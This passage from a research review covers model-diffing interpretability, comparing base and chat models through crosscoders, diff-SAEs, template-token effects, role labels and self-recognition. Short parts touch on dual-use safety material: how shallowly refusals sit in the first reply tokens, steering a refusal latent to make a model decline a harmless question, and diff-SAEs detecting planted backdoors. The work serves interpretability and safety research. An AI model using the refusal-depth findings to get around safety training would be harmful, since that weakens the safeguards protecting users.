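|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune of it | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

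BatchTopK still mislabels about one latent in eight on the two Llama models, so its near-perfect result on Gemma does not fully carry over. A count of zero also doesn't mean that nothing changed. In the medical comparison, no BatchTopK latent had a relative decoder norm of 0.9, but 13 had both ratios below 0.2.

### Why BatchTopK helps

BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced for SAEs in 2024, replaces the penalty with a quota. For a batch of $n$ tokens, training multiplies each latent's activation on each token by the sum of its two decoder vectors' lengths, keeps the $n\times k$ largest values, with $k = 100$ here, and sets the others to zero. Because the quota applies to the whole batch, a complicated token can have more than 100 active latents and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the quota, so the result for one token doesn't depend on the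 others in its batch.

Within the quota, long decoder vectors carry no penalty. In the shrinkage example, keeping the base vector of length 0.3 now removes an error of 0.09 without adding a penalty, so training no longer favors deleting it. In the decoupling example, the three-latent solution activates one latent on each of the 20 tokens, which uses 20 places in the quota. The two-latent solution activates two on each of the 10 shared tokens and one on each of the other 10, which uses 30. The three-latent solution therefore leaves 10 more places for other concepts, but it takes up an extra entry in the dictionary, so its advantage could be smaller when the dictionary is short of room.

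### The latents that bear on the persona

To interpret the latents, Minder and colleagues read passages from five ranges of activation strength, guessed what each latent represents and tested the guess on prompts they wrote themselves. They describe 15 latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only group in detail. Five concern refusals, and five concern the form of a message or a task, such as requests for a summary, a rewrite or a long answer. Of the remaining five, one is active on questions about the assistant's own experiences, one on questions it lacks the information to answer, one on requests that leave something out, and two on false statements by the user.

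Their test prompts come in contrasting pairs:

| Latent | Prompt | Peak activation | Contrasting prompt | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2138, personal questions | "When were you scared?" | 57.1 | "When are people scared?" | 15.7 |
| 6583, limits of knowledge | "What is the current Gold price?" | 52.4 | "What determines the current Gold price?" | 0 |
| 6583, limits of knowledge | "How did the Giants play in the MLB yesterday?" | 46.4 | "Who are the Giants?" | 0 |
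| 14350, false statements | "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" | 48.0 | "The Eiffel tower is in Paris" | 0 |

Latent 2138 relates most directly to the assistant as a character. It is active on questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, and most strongly on questions about Gemma itself. Its activation is more than three times as high when the question about fear is addressed to the model as when it is about people in general. These two prompts differ in tense as well as person, and comparing them cannot show whether the latent responds specifically to questions addressed to Gemma or to any "you". The latent also responds to the general question, though less strongly, which suggests that the topic of emotion contributes to its activation.

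The latent passes both tests. Its error ratio is about zero, but its reconstruction ratio of 0.43 is among the highest of the 134 and close to the limit of 0.5. Other latents therefore supply part of the same direction to the base model's reconstruction. Some overlap is expected, since people in ordinary text often ask one another how they feel. Only the rest of the direction looks specific to the chat model.

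The L1 crosscoder, a second dictionary, also supports this reading. Its chat-only latent 68066 is active on questions about Gemma itself and on requests for its opinions, with an error ratio of 0.06 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.28. Two crosscoders with different training objectives learned similar latents, which makes an accident of training less likely. The L1 penalty makes latent 68066 hard to find, however. It ranks 2,686th of the 3,176 by relative decoder norm, so a researcher reading the latents in that order would first go through about 2,700 others, most of them artifacts.

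The pairs for latent 6583 are cleaner, because each keeps the topic and changes only whether the answer requires information the model doesn't have. A chat model without a search tool can explain what moves the gold price but can't look up the current price. A base model probably has little use for this distinction, because its task is to predict what the author of a web page writes, and that author often knows yesterday's score. This latent therefore fits the idea of a persona with its own situation, which includes being cut off from current events. The L1 crosscoder also has a counterpart to it, latent 57717, which is active when users ask for things beyond the model's knowledge or abilities.

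Latent 14350 is active when the user states something false. Latent 62019 behaves similarly but is more active on template tokens, and it has the highest relative decoder norm of all the chat-only latents. These two latents are less closely tied to the assistant persona, because detecting errors is also useful for predicting ordinary text. But an assistant has to decide whether to correct the user, and a latent that carries information about the error to the start of the reply could help with that. The link to actual corrections is a guess, because the evidence for these two latents, as for latent 2138, is only where they are active.

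There is evidence that the refusal latents causally affect Gemma's responses. One is active on requests for harmful instructions and another on stereotypes about groups of people. When Minder and colleagues added the first to the harmless question "How do I make cheese?", Gemma began by declining, citing safety and complexity. When they added the second at five times the strength, it began with a warning against stereotypes. In both cases, Gemma went on to discuss cheese.

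### Whether the directions are new

Even with Latent Scaling, a crosscoder can still mistake an old direction in a new context for a new direction. In the decoupling example, a chat-only latent for the 5 tokens where only the chat model uses the concept would pass with both ratios at 0, although the base model uses the same direction on 15 other tokens. Latent 2138 could also be an old direction that the chat model uses in a new context.

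Minder and colleagues offer one piece of indirect evidence that somewhat favours new directions. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent that the base model uses about as strongly as the chat model does, or more strongly. The L1 crosscoder did have such near-identical pairs. However, this comparison would miss a match with a similarity of 0.8, or any direction that the dictionary lacks. For refusals, results from the tied crosscoder favoured reuse of existing directions instead.

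Steering the other model with a translated direction is a more direct check, and the results give some reason for caution. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two chat models with different architectures, using the 500 features from each model that a BatchTopK crosscoder rated most exclusive to it. Many of the features changed both models' behaviour in much the same way. A base model and its chat version are far more alike than these two, so at least as many directions would probably carry over between them.

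Another limit is that Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models, and some of the persona may form in later layers. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Dumas, Minder and Nanda describe replacing Gemma 2 2B's base layers with chat layers a few at a time. With half of the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's bluntness. When asked who had trained it, the mixed model at first answered that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It correctly named Gemma and Google only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. Dumas and colleagues suppose that the chat layers represented being a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most common in their training text. If so, a crosscoder at layer 13 could find a latent for questions about the assistant but miss the part of the model that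 holds its name.

### SAEs on the chat model and on the difference

BatchTopK removes the false chat-only latents but still favours shared ones, because they reduce the error in both models. A latent that reduces it by 0.6 in each model takes a place in the quota ahead of one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by giving each model its own quota. The crosscoder then produced more chat-only latents, but Latent Decoupling increased and the number of chat-specific latents did not, so the bias that excludes some real chat-only latents also excludes false ones.

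Because this bias may make crosscoders miss subtler differences, Dumas and colleagues tried two simpler dictionaries, both with BatchTopK, on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained an ordinary SAE on the chat model alone, then applied Latent Scaling to it. They also trained an SAE, often called a diff-SAE, on the difference between the two models' activations, $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)-\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$. Both SAEs found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did. These latents were easy to interpret and, unlike the crosscoder's, were active about as often as shared ones.

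The diff-SAE works well because it is trained on the difference between the two models' activations, which cancels whatever they have in common. A concept with strength 1.0 in both models disappears from the data, while one with strengths 1.0 and 0.3 leaves 0.7 behind, so the dictionary doesn't use latents on concepts the models share equally. When Dumas and colleagues added each dictionary's reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's later layers on the result, the diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's output and the crosscoder about 60%. Dictionary size doesn't explain the advantage, since a diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, also found that a diff-SAE isolated a planted behaviour far better than a crosscoder did, though in a much smaller model and without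 testing a BatchTopK crosscoder.

Neither the diff-SAE nor the SAE on the chat model settles whether a direction is new, but they treat an old direction in a new context differently. In the decoupling example, the diff-SAE receives the direction on the 5 tokens where only the chat model uses it, and would probably learn a latent for them, as the crosscoder would. The SAE on the chat model would have a single latent for all 15 tokens where the chat model uses the direction. The base model has the concept on 10 of these, so the ratio is 0.67 and the latent doesn't count as chat-specific. Dumas and colleagues consider this a weakness because the method misses changes in how a direction is used. It is an advantage when looking for new directions, because a latent counts as chat-specific only if the base model lacks the concept on most tokens where the chat model uses it.

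Dumas and colleagues also tried the reverse, applying an SAE trained on the base model to the chat model, as Wang and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. On Gemma, they could not interpret the latents that this method identified as chat-specific. The possible reasons they suggest include interference from the template tokens, a dictionary that was too small and the lack of a steering step to filter the candidates. The base and chat models may also have differed too much, since full post-training changes a model more than the brief fine-tuning that Wang and colleagues studied.

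## How much chat behaviour depends on the template tokens

Gemma's chat template adds only five tokens to each turn, so template tokens are a small minority in all but the shortest messages. But Minder and colleagues found that 40% of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, or about 54, have more than half of their activations on template tokens.

The share varies widely among the latents they describe individually:

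| Latent | What it responds to | Activations on template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 38009 | The model has just refused | 96.6% |
| 4622 | Requests for detailed information | 93.3% |
| 50586 | Jokes | 68.3% |
| 54087 | Requests to rewrite something | 58.7% |
| 6583 | Questions beyond the model's knowledge | 38.7% |
| 2138 | Personal questions, especially about Gemma | 27.5% |
| 14350 | False statements by the user | 16.0% |

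The latents at the top of the table mostly depend on a whole message. The end of a refusal and the length of answer the user wants are clearest once the message is over, and the next tokens belong to the template. But a false statement may be recognisable after a few words.

The 40% figure depends on the cut-off and on the dictionary. Of the 15 latents that Minder and colleagues describe in detail, five pass the 50% cut-off, and three more lie between 47% and 50%. Latents for much the same concept can also fire on different tokens in different dictionaries. The L1 crosscoder's latent for questions about Gemma itself has 72% of its activations on template tokens, compared with 27.5% for latent 2138. For latents that represent the limits of the model's knowledge, the figures are 93% in the L1 crosscoder and 39% in the BatchTopK one.

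### The hybrid-model test

To measure how much the latents matter for the model's output, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They ran both on the same conversation and took the base model's activation at layer 13. They then added the chat vectors of a chosen set of latents $S$, each at its current activation strength:

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{hybrid}}=\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}f_j.$$

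The chat model's remaining layers computed next-token probabilities from the result. If the chosen latents capture much of the difference between the two models, these probabilities should be close to those of the real chat model.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how close they are. For the hybrid's probabilities $p$ and the chat model's probabilities $q$, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

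where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $t$. It is zero if the two agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens are possible. The hybrid gives each a probability of 0.5, while the chat model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is then $0.5\ln 5+0.5\ln 0.556$, or about 0.51.

The test used 512 conversations, with user requests from an existing dataset and replies from Gemma's chat model. Minder and colleagues averaged the divergence over the full replies and, separately, over the second to tenth tokens of each reply. They started from the base activation with no latents added. The later layers come from the chat model in every condition, so the test covers only differences already present at layer 13.

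Replacing the crosscoder's entire reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation cut the divergence by 59% over full replies and by 78% over the nine early tokens. This was the best result the crosscoder could achieve. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

They then split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms into halves. Over the nine early tokens, the more chat-specific half cut the divergence by 50% and the other half cut it by 6%. The more chat-specific half is about 2% of the dictionary but produces nearly two-thirds of the reduction that the whole dictionary does. That half contains 1,588 latents, so the 50% can't all be attributed to the 134 chat-only latents.

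The next version of the test used no latents at all. At every template token, the later layers received the chat model's real activation, and at every other token they received the base model's. This left a divergence of 0.507 over the nine early tokens and 0.239 over full replies, which is as good as or slightly better than the more chat-specific half of the latents. (The first reply token had to be left out of the comparison because the model predicts it at the template's final line break, where this version supplies the right activation by design.)

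These numbers also give a rough estimate of the template's share. If 0.507 is about half of the original divergence, the original was about 1.0 over the early tokens. Minder and colleagues found that the original divergence was less than a third as large over full replies, or roughly 0.3. The template tokens would then remove about half of the divergence at the start of a reply, but perhaps only a quarter over the whole reply.

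Minder and colleagues repeated the experiments with the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS conversations and found a similar pattern, although Gemma had not written the replies in those conversations.

Half of the early gap is a lot for a handful of tokens, but the activations at those tokens carry information about more than the format. By layer 13, the chat model has had many chances to copy information from the user's message to the template tokens after it. Latent 4622, for example, reaches 82.2 when the user asks for a detailed apple cake recipe but stays at 0 when the user asks for a one-sentence recipe, although the template tokens are the same. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin et al., 2025) found that refusal decisions in various chat models rely heavily on information gathered at template positions. The pattern may extend beyond refusals and beyond Gemma, since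 one persona-related latent in GPT-4o peaks where the assistant's turn opens.

### Why the first tokens of a reply matter most

A language model predicts each token from everything before it, including the reply so far. Minder and colleagues measured the divergence on replies that the chat model had already written. The first ten tokens of such a reply often establish its tone and whether it answers or declines, so a base model can continue in the same way.

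The first few words of a reply can strongly affect whether a model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of two base models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models could already continue a refusal once it had begun, so post-training could produce most of the safe behaviour by making those opening words more likely.

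Qi and colleagues also compared the base and chat models token by token on harmful answers to these instructions. The models diverged much more at the first few tokens than at later ones. The same early peak appeared in the conversations that Minder and colleagues used, which were not chosen for harmful content, so it isn't limited to refusals.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the peak. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so later tokens contribute little to the training signal. The first updates to the base model therefore mostly change the probabilities of early tokens.

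The peak is not inevitable, however. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a safety training method that uses a model's reasoning. On safety prompts, the model differed strongly before and after this training throughout the reply, while on general prompts the difference stayed small. Template tokens may have less influence over a whole reply in a model trained this way, but checking this would require repeating the hybrid test on such a model.

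Even in Gemma 2 2B, some differences between the chat and base models appear well into a reply. Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, examined a reply to an inappropriate request that involved translating a phrase. At one point in the reply, the chat model continued with the word "you", while the base model gave a probability of 0.99 to a quotation mark. When the base model continued after the quotation mark, it translated the phrase in 92% of runs, compared with 71% after "you".

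Crosscoders capture these later differences poorly. Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid only the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. This reduced the divergence slightly more than the crosscoder's own reconstruction did over full replies, but less than half as much over the nine early tokens. The latents therefore capture how Gemma begins a reply better than how it continues.

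The missing part isn't beyond the reach of a dictionary. The diff-SAE that Dumas and colleagues trained leaves out much less of it: its reconstruction error closed only 30% of the gap, while the crosscoder's closed about 60%. (The shares closed by a dictionary's reconstruction and by its error need not add up to 100%, because the later layers don't respond to the two parts independently.)

### Whether the base model's inexperience explains the result

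One objection to these results is that the base model's activations at template tokens may differ from the chat model's simply because the base model never learned the turn-marker format.

According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the embeddings of the Laguna models' chat tokens (the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input) were random before pre-training and stayed random until mid-training, a stage before the main post-training. In M.1, the mismatch between these embeddings and ordinary ones then caused instability in training.

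Unfamiliar tokens can also disrupt a base model's output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when prompts used the chat template, so the researchers gave it plain prompts and gave the chat model formatted ones. On questions that invited introspection, "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's answers and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. The researchers acknowledge that using different prompts mixes the effect of post-training with that of the template, and they suggest showing the base model a few examples in a matching format instead.

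For Gemma, the objection applies to both the latents and the hybrid test. If the base model's activation at a turn marker is partly noise, many directions will be missing from it, and a latent that is active there can pass the tests for being chat-specific too easily. In the hybrid, the later layers may predict poorly because they receive this noise. Supplying the chat model's activations at template tokens would then partly repair damage caused by the template. Supplying template activations from an unrelated conversation could separate the two effects, because it would restore the format but not the information about the user's request.

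The crosscoder in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, by Kissane and colleagues, is a partial control for the latents because it used plain-text speaker labels instead of turn markers. Using their own cutoffs, Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only latents in it, or 1.6% of its dictionary, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder, which was trained with the official template. They suggest that the missing template may explain part of this difference, along with the smaller dictionary. Some of the 265 have the L1 faults, but others appear to be specific to the chat model, so chat-only latents do not require special tokens.

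In the second control, which used Llama 3 models, Minder and colleagues replaced several template tokens with ordinary ones, such as line breaks and hash signs, because some of the originals have very unusual embeddings. BatchTopK crosscoders still found chat-only latents, and most passed the test that screens out latents falsely identified as chat-only. The base model handles the new format more easily, but the format is unfamiliar to the chat model, so this control may hide some of what post-training tied to the original tokens.

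Gemma's template gives another reason to doubt that the base model's inexperience explains everything. Its role names and line breaks are ordinary tokens that are common in the base model's training data, though seldom in this arrangement. More importantly, an unfamiliar format would affect all requests alike, whereas latent 4622 distinguishes a long recipe from a short one. The objection is strongest against the template-only version of the hybrid test, which neither control can replace, so that version's numbers are best read as an upper estimate of how much chat behaviour the template tokens carry at layer 13.

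### Changing only the role label

Experiments within chat models avoid the objection because these models have learned their templates. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model treats the same wrong statement differently depending on who appears to have made it. The tests covered 12 model-task pairs across nine models, most with 30 problems each.

They inserted an error, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into a model's own reasoning on a problem. They kept the problems where the model carried on without correcting the error, then asked it to check its work. In the comparison conditions, they first repeated the error in a user message, a tool's response or a system message marked as memory. An automatic check confirmed that the text of the claim was byte-for-byte identical. Another language model judged whether the reply explicitly rejected the claim.

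On the maths problems, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the error when it appeared only in its own reasoning. It rejected the error in 60% of cases when a user message repeated it and in 87% when the memory block did, but in only 3% when it came from a tool. At least one outside role significantly increased the rejection rate in 10 of the 12 combinations.

Repeating the error also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues checked how much of the increase came from the role. On Qwen2.5 72B, a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 percentage points, which was not significant. They also varied the wrapping step by step:

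| How the error is presented again | Explicit corrections |
|---|---|
| Not repeated | 16.7% |
| In plain brackets | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7% |
| In a tag with no role | 40.0% |
| In a system message marked as memory | 70.0% |

A visible boundary thus accounts for up to 23 points, and the last step adds another 30. That step changes both the role and the name of the tag, but Chen and colleagues attribute the 30 points to the role. When they kept the system role and replaced "memory" with a nonsense word, the model corrected fewer errors, so some of the increase comes from the meaning of the word.

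The role also affected which errors the models accepted. On maths problems it had solved, Qwen2.5 72B adopted a wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from an outside role. However, one sentence telling the model to trust the memory block without checking raised the rate for claims in that block to 70%, so the role label sets a default that instructions can override.

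The correction rates measure whether a model mentions an error more than whether it can find the right answer. Models often recomputed the correct result without mentioning the mistake, and relabelling made little difference to their final answers. Relabelling also has less effect on correction rates when a model already points out its own errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so in every case under all conditions.

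Chen and colleagues think that instruction tuning causes the difference because it rewards models far more for responding to outside messages than for examining their own reasoning. Their experiment shows that role labels matter in chat models, but it can't show that post-training is the cause because it didn't include a base model for comparison. A base model might also treat speakers differently, since people in ordinary dialogue contradict others more readily than themselves.

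## How chat models mark their own turn and refer to themselves

If a role label affects whether a chat model corrects an error, the model's activations presumably contain some information about whose message it is processing. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in 25 open-weight chat models.

The word "self" covers several things in this field. Turn ownership means treating a message as one's own because the chat template labels it as the assistant's. Self-recognition means using only the text itself to tell that one generated it, wherever it appears. Self-description is what a model states about itself, for example that it is an AI made by Google. Having experiences would mean that there is something it is like to be the model. Li and colleagues measure only turn ownership. They give every model the same prepared texts,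 so their results don't depend on which model generated a text, and they leave experience aside because there is no accepted external test for it.

### The self-index

The test uses 150 neutral descriptions that contain no "I" or "you", such as an account of three entries on a ledger page. Li and colleagues make three versions of each, using the model's own template to put the text in an assistant, user or system message, and follow it with the same user question. The versions differ only in how the text's role is marked.

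If the model treated all roles alike, the three versions would lie about equally far apart in its activations. If it marks its own turn, the user and system versions should lie close together and the assistant version should stand apart. Let $D_{XY}$ be the distance between the activations for the same text in roles $X$ and $Y$. The distance ratio for the assistant role is

$$R_A=\frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU}+D_{AS})/2}.$$

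Suppose the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 units from each. Then $R_A$ is 0.25, and the corresponding ratios for the user and system roles are both 1.6. A layer carries the self-index if $R_A$ is the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of 75 held-out texts, either on the message itself or at the point where the reply begins. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth carries it.

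Li and colleagues then asked each model who wrote the message, with "you", "the user" and "the system" as options. They counted a model as recognising its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages.

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Self-index, and recognises its own messages | Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-5.3-Flash, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B |
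| Self-index only | GLM-4.6V-Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, phi-4, Granite-4.1-30B, Granite-4.2-30B |
| Neither | Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Seed-OSS-36B, OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Apertus-8B, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, MiMo-7B-RL, MiMo-VL-7B, Moonlight-16B-A3B |

All seven models that recognised their own messages were among the 13, out of 25, that have a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability of this would be $\binom{13}{7}/\binom{25}{7}$, or about 0.004. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because several of the models are closely related. The 10-point margin for recognition is also lenient. Qwen3.8-27B answers "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for others, but EXAONE answers "you" for only 17% of its own messages.

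All of these models learned a chat template, but 12 of them did not set the assistant's message apart. The models' next-token predictions are consistent with this. In models with neither property, the KL divergence between predictions for the assistant version and those for the other two versions was a median of only 0.46 times the divergence between the user and system versions. The ratio was 1.3 in models with only the index and 5.1 in those that also recognised their messages.

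The result can depend on the order of the conversation. In the main test the message comes first, which is unusual for an assistant message. When the message followed a user's request instead, Gemma-4-31B did have a self-index at the start of its reply, at 40 of its 60 layers, and it recognised its own messages.

### Installing the self-index in a user message

To test whether models use the self-index, Li and colleagues edited it in six of the seven recognising models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. At each layer they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differ most. They then replaced a message's values along those directions with the values from the same text in the other role, and left everything else unchanged. With the eight directions as the columns of a matrix $B$, the edit is

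$$\mathbf{x}\leftarrow\mathbf{x}+(\mathbf{y}B-\mathbf{x}B)B^{\top},$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation to edit and $\mathbf{y}$ the activation at the same token in the other version.

When an assistant message received the user's values, the rate of "you" fell to 7% or less in every case. The reverse edit, called installation, gives a user message the assistant's values. It made all the models label more of the user's messages as their own, but by very different amounts. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, the rate for user messages rose from 4% to about 53%, compared with 80% for real assistant messages. In GLM-5.3-Flash it rose from zero to only about 3%. Editing 64 directions per layer strengthened the effect in every case and brought Qwen3.8-27B up to the level of a real assistant message. Editing eight random directions changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points.

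A guessing game tested whether the self-index matters when nobody asks about authorship. One player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. A message announces that its writer is the setter. The model should reply "Go ahead" if the message is the assistant's and guess if it is the user's. When the assistant had made the announcement, gpt-oss-120b acted as the setter in every game, and removing the self-index reduced this to none. When the user had made it, installing the self-index made the model act as the setter in 20% of games. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, removal had no effect and installation changed 5% or 25% of the games, depending on the system prompt. The eight directions therefore carry some, but often not all, of the information a model uses to tell who wrote a message. The edits did little other damage, and the models still correctly answered at least 93%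 of questions about the message's content and of unrelated multiplications.

In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, the edits worked mainly at the tokens that close the message. Gemma 2 2B's latents for refusals and for requests for detail are also most active on template tokens.

### How much of it is formatting

Some templates add more than a role name to assistant messages. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block in front of each one, which also shifts the position of every later token. Correcting the positions barely changed the probability of "you" (0.791 instead of 0.795). Without reasoning, removing the block shrank the self-index from all 64 layers to nine early ones and lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning, the index remained at 51 layers and the model still claimed 63% of its own messages. The gpt-oss models depended less on their extra tokens.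 When Li and colleagues hid these tokens from later positions, the share of its own messages that each model claimed fell from 77% to 61% for gpt-oss-20b and from 97% to 94% for gpt-oss-120b.

Installation shows that the model uses the installed activations, but it doesn't show whether the role name or the extra tokens produced them. Li and colleagues argue that installation rules out surface formatting as the explanation, because the user message has none. However, the installed values come from a version of the message that had the formatting.

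They also point out that phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index although their templates add nothing to assistant messages. But neither model recognises its own messages, and all seven models that do in the main test have templates with extra formatting. Formatting also complicates their comparison of Qwen models. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B share Qwen3.8-27B's architecture but lack the index, and Li and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning on agent tasks may create it. The two older models' templates also lack the empty reasoning block, which may explain the difference equally well. Gemma-4-31B's success in the more natural order is better evidence that formatting isn't the full explanation, because its template distinguishes the roles only by name.

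The study includes no base models, so it can't show whether post-training creates the self-index or strengthens a distinction between speakers that the base model already makes.

### Recognising text from its style

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, tested whether the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B could recognise their own text. They showed each model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. The chat model told its own text from human text with 57%, 61% and 66% accuracy on three datasets and was no better than chance on a fourth. The base model was at chance on all four. In a separate test with pairs of texts, the chat model could barely tell its own text from other chat models' after the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length. It may therefore recognise the style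 of chat models in general more than its own.

A base model might fail this test only because it is bad at answering questions, so Ackerman and Panickssery also examined the models' activations. They found a direction by averaging the difference between the chat model's activations for its own texts and for human texts. Adding this direction at layer 16 could make the chat model label practically any text as its own, and removing it cut the rate of such answers from about 50% to under 30%. The model's own texts activated the direction more than human texts did, in the base model as well. The activation correlated with the answer only in the chat model, and only weakly (little more than 0.1). Post-training seems to have linked an existing sensitivity to style to judgments about who wrote a text.

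*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a similar gap between activations and answers in six pairs of base and post-trained models. The task was to judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI, so it did not test whether models recognise their own writing. Simple classifiers could read the correct answer from the activations both before and after post-training, but the models' own answers hardly used this information, and post-training made those answers worse on average. In a further experiment, 2,000 correctly labelled examples were enough to make one base model's answers on similar news texts almost perfect.

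Other tests have found little self-recognition. Most of the ten models in *Know Thyself?* (2025) rarely claimed any text as their own, and when they had to name which of the ten had written a text, they did about as well as chance.

### The Assistant as the reference persona

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct does much better. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked it whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries, roughly 30 from each source. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own summaries and close to zero to having written human ones. But it was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries, so it may be detecting any text it could have written, including text it didn't write.

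Which text the model claims to have written also depends on its persona. G. had it write summaries under 22 system prompts of the form "You are a pirate", then judge whether it had written them, both under each of those prompts and with no persona (the default Assistant). The default Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with a probability of 0.05, although the same network had written both. Personas claimed their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78.

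Entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, predicts many of these judgements:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v.$$

If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one has a probability of 0.99, it is about 0.06. For the default Assistant, G. compared its average entropy on a persona's text with that persona's entropy on the same text:

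$$\Delta H_p=H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p)-H_p(\text{text}_p).$$

The Assistant was less likely to claim the text when this gap was larger (a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 personas). This rule fails for distinctive characters such as the pirate and the dragon. The pirate claims the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, but the dragon claims the pirate's with probability 0.30. For these characters, a better predictor is how far their entropy falls below the Assistant's on the same text, whoever wrote it.

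G. tried 23 personas, including the Assistant, as the standard of comparison. The Assistant ranked in the top three for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, but between 15th and 22nd for characters close to it, so it is not a universal standard. G. suggests that the model compares "I wrote this" with "the Assistant wrote this", because each persona is an offset from the Assistant in the activations. The offset part of this explanation is weak, since offsets could be measured from any persona. The correlations come from a single model and 30 news articles, and G. did not identify the mechanism.

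### Generating text and reading it

A model's entropy also differs between text it generated and text from elsewhere. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of five chat models on their own and one another's replies to the same 20 questions. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such pattern for the chat version's replies, but it had not generated those replies itself.

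A test on OLMo 3 32B is fairer, because each training checkpoint was tested on text it had generated. The base model showed essentially no drop in entropy on its own text. After supervised fine-tuning, entropy was lower on the model's own text only when that text was in an assistant turn. Preference optimisation extended the effect to user turns and unformatted text, and reinforcement learning strengthened it.

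G. and Lindsey describe this as implicit recognition, but it may not require any representation of "self". Even base models tend to be more confident about the next token after an unsurprising one, and most tokens in a chat model's own replies are unsurprising to it. Steering Llama along a direction for surprise changed its entropy. G. and Lindsey acknowledge that post-training could amplify this ordinary process until it looks like recognition.

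Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can also report explicitly whether someone else wrote the opening of its answer. It seems to do this by comparing the answer with the one it was going to give. G. and Lindsey let the model finish an answer, then replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those for a different question, and the model's report often flipped. The part of the edit that lay along the entropy and surprise directions had no effect, so the explicit report relies on something else. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check against earlier intentions. G. and Lindsey did not run the explicit test on a base model, so the difference they found between base and chat models concerns only entropy.

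### Self-description and experience

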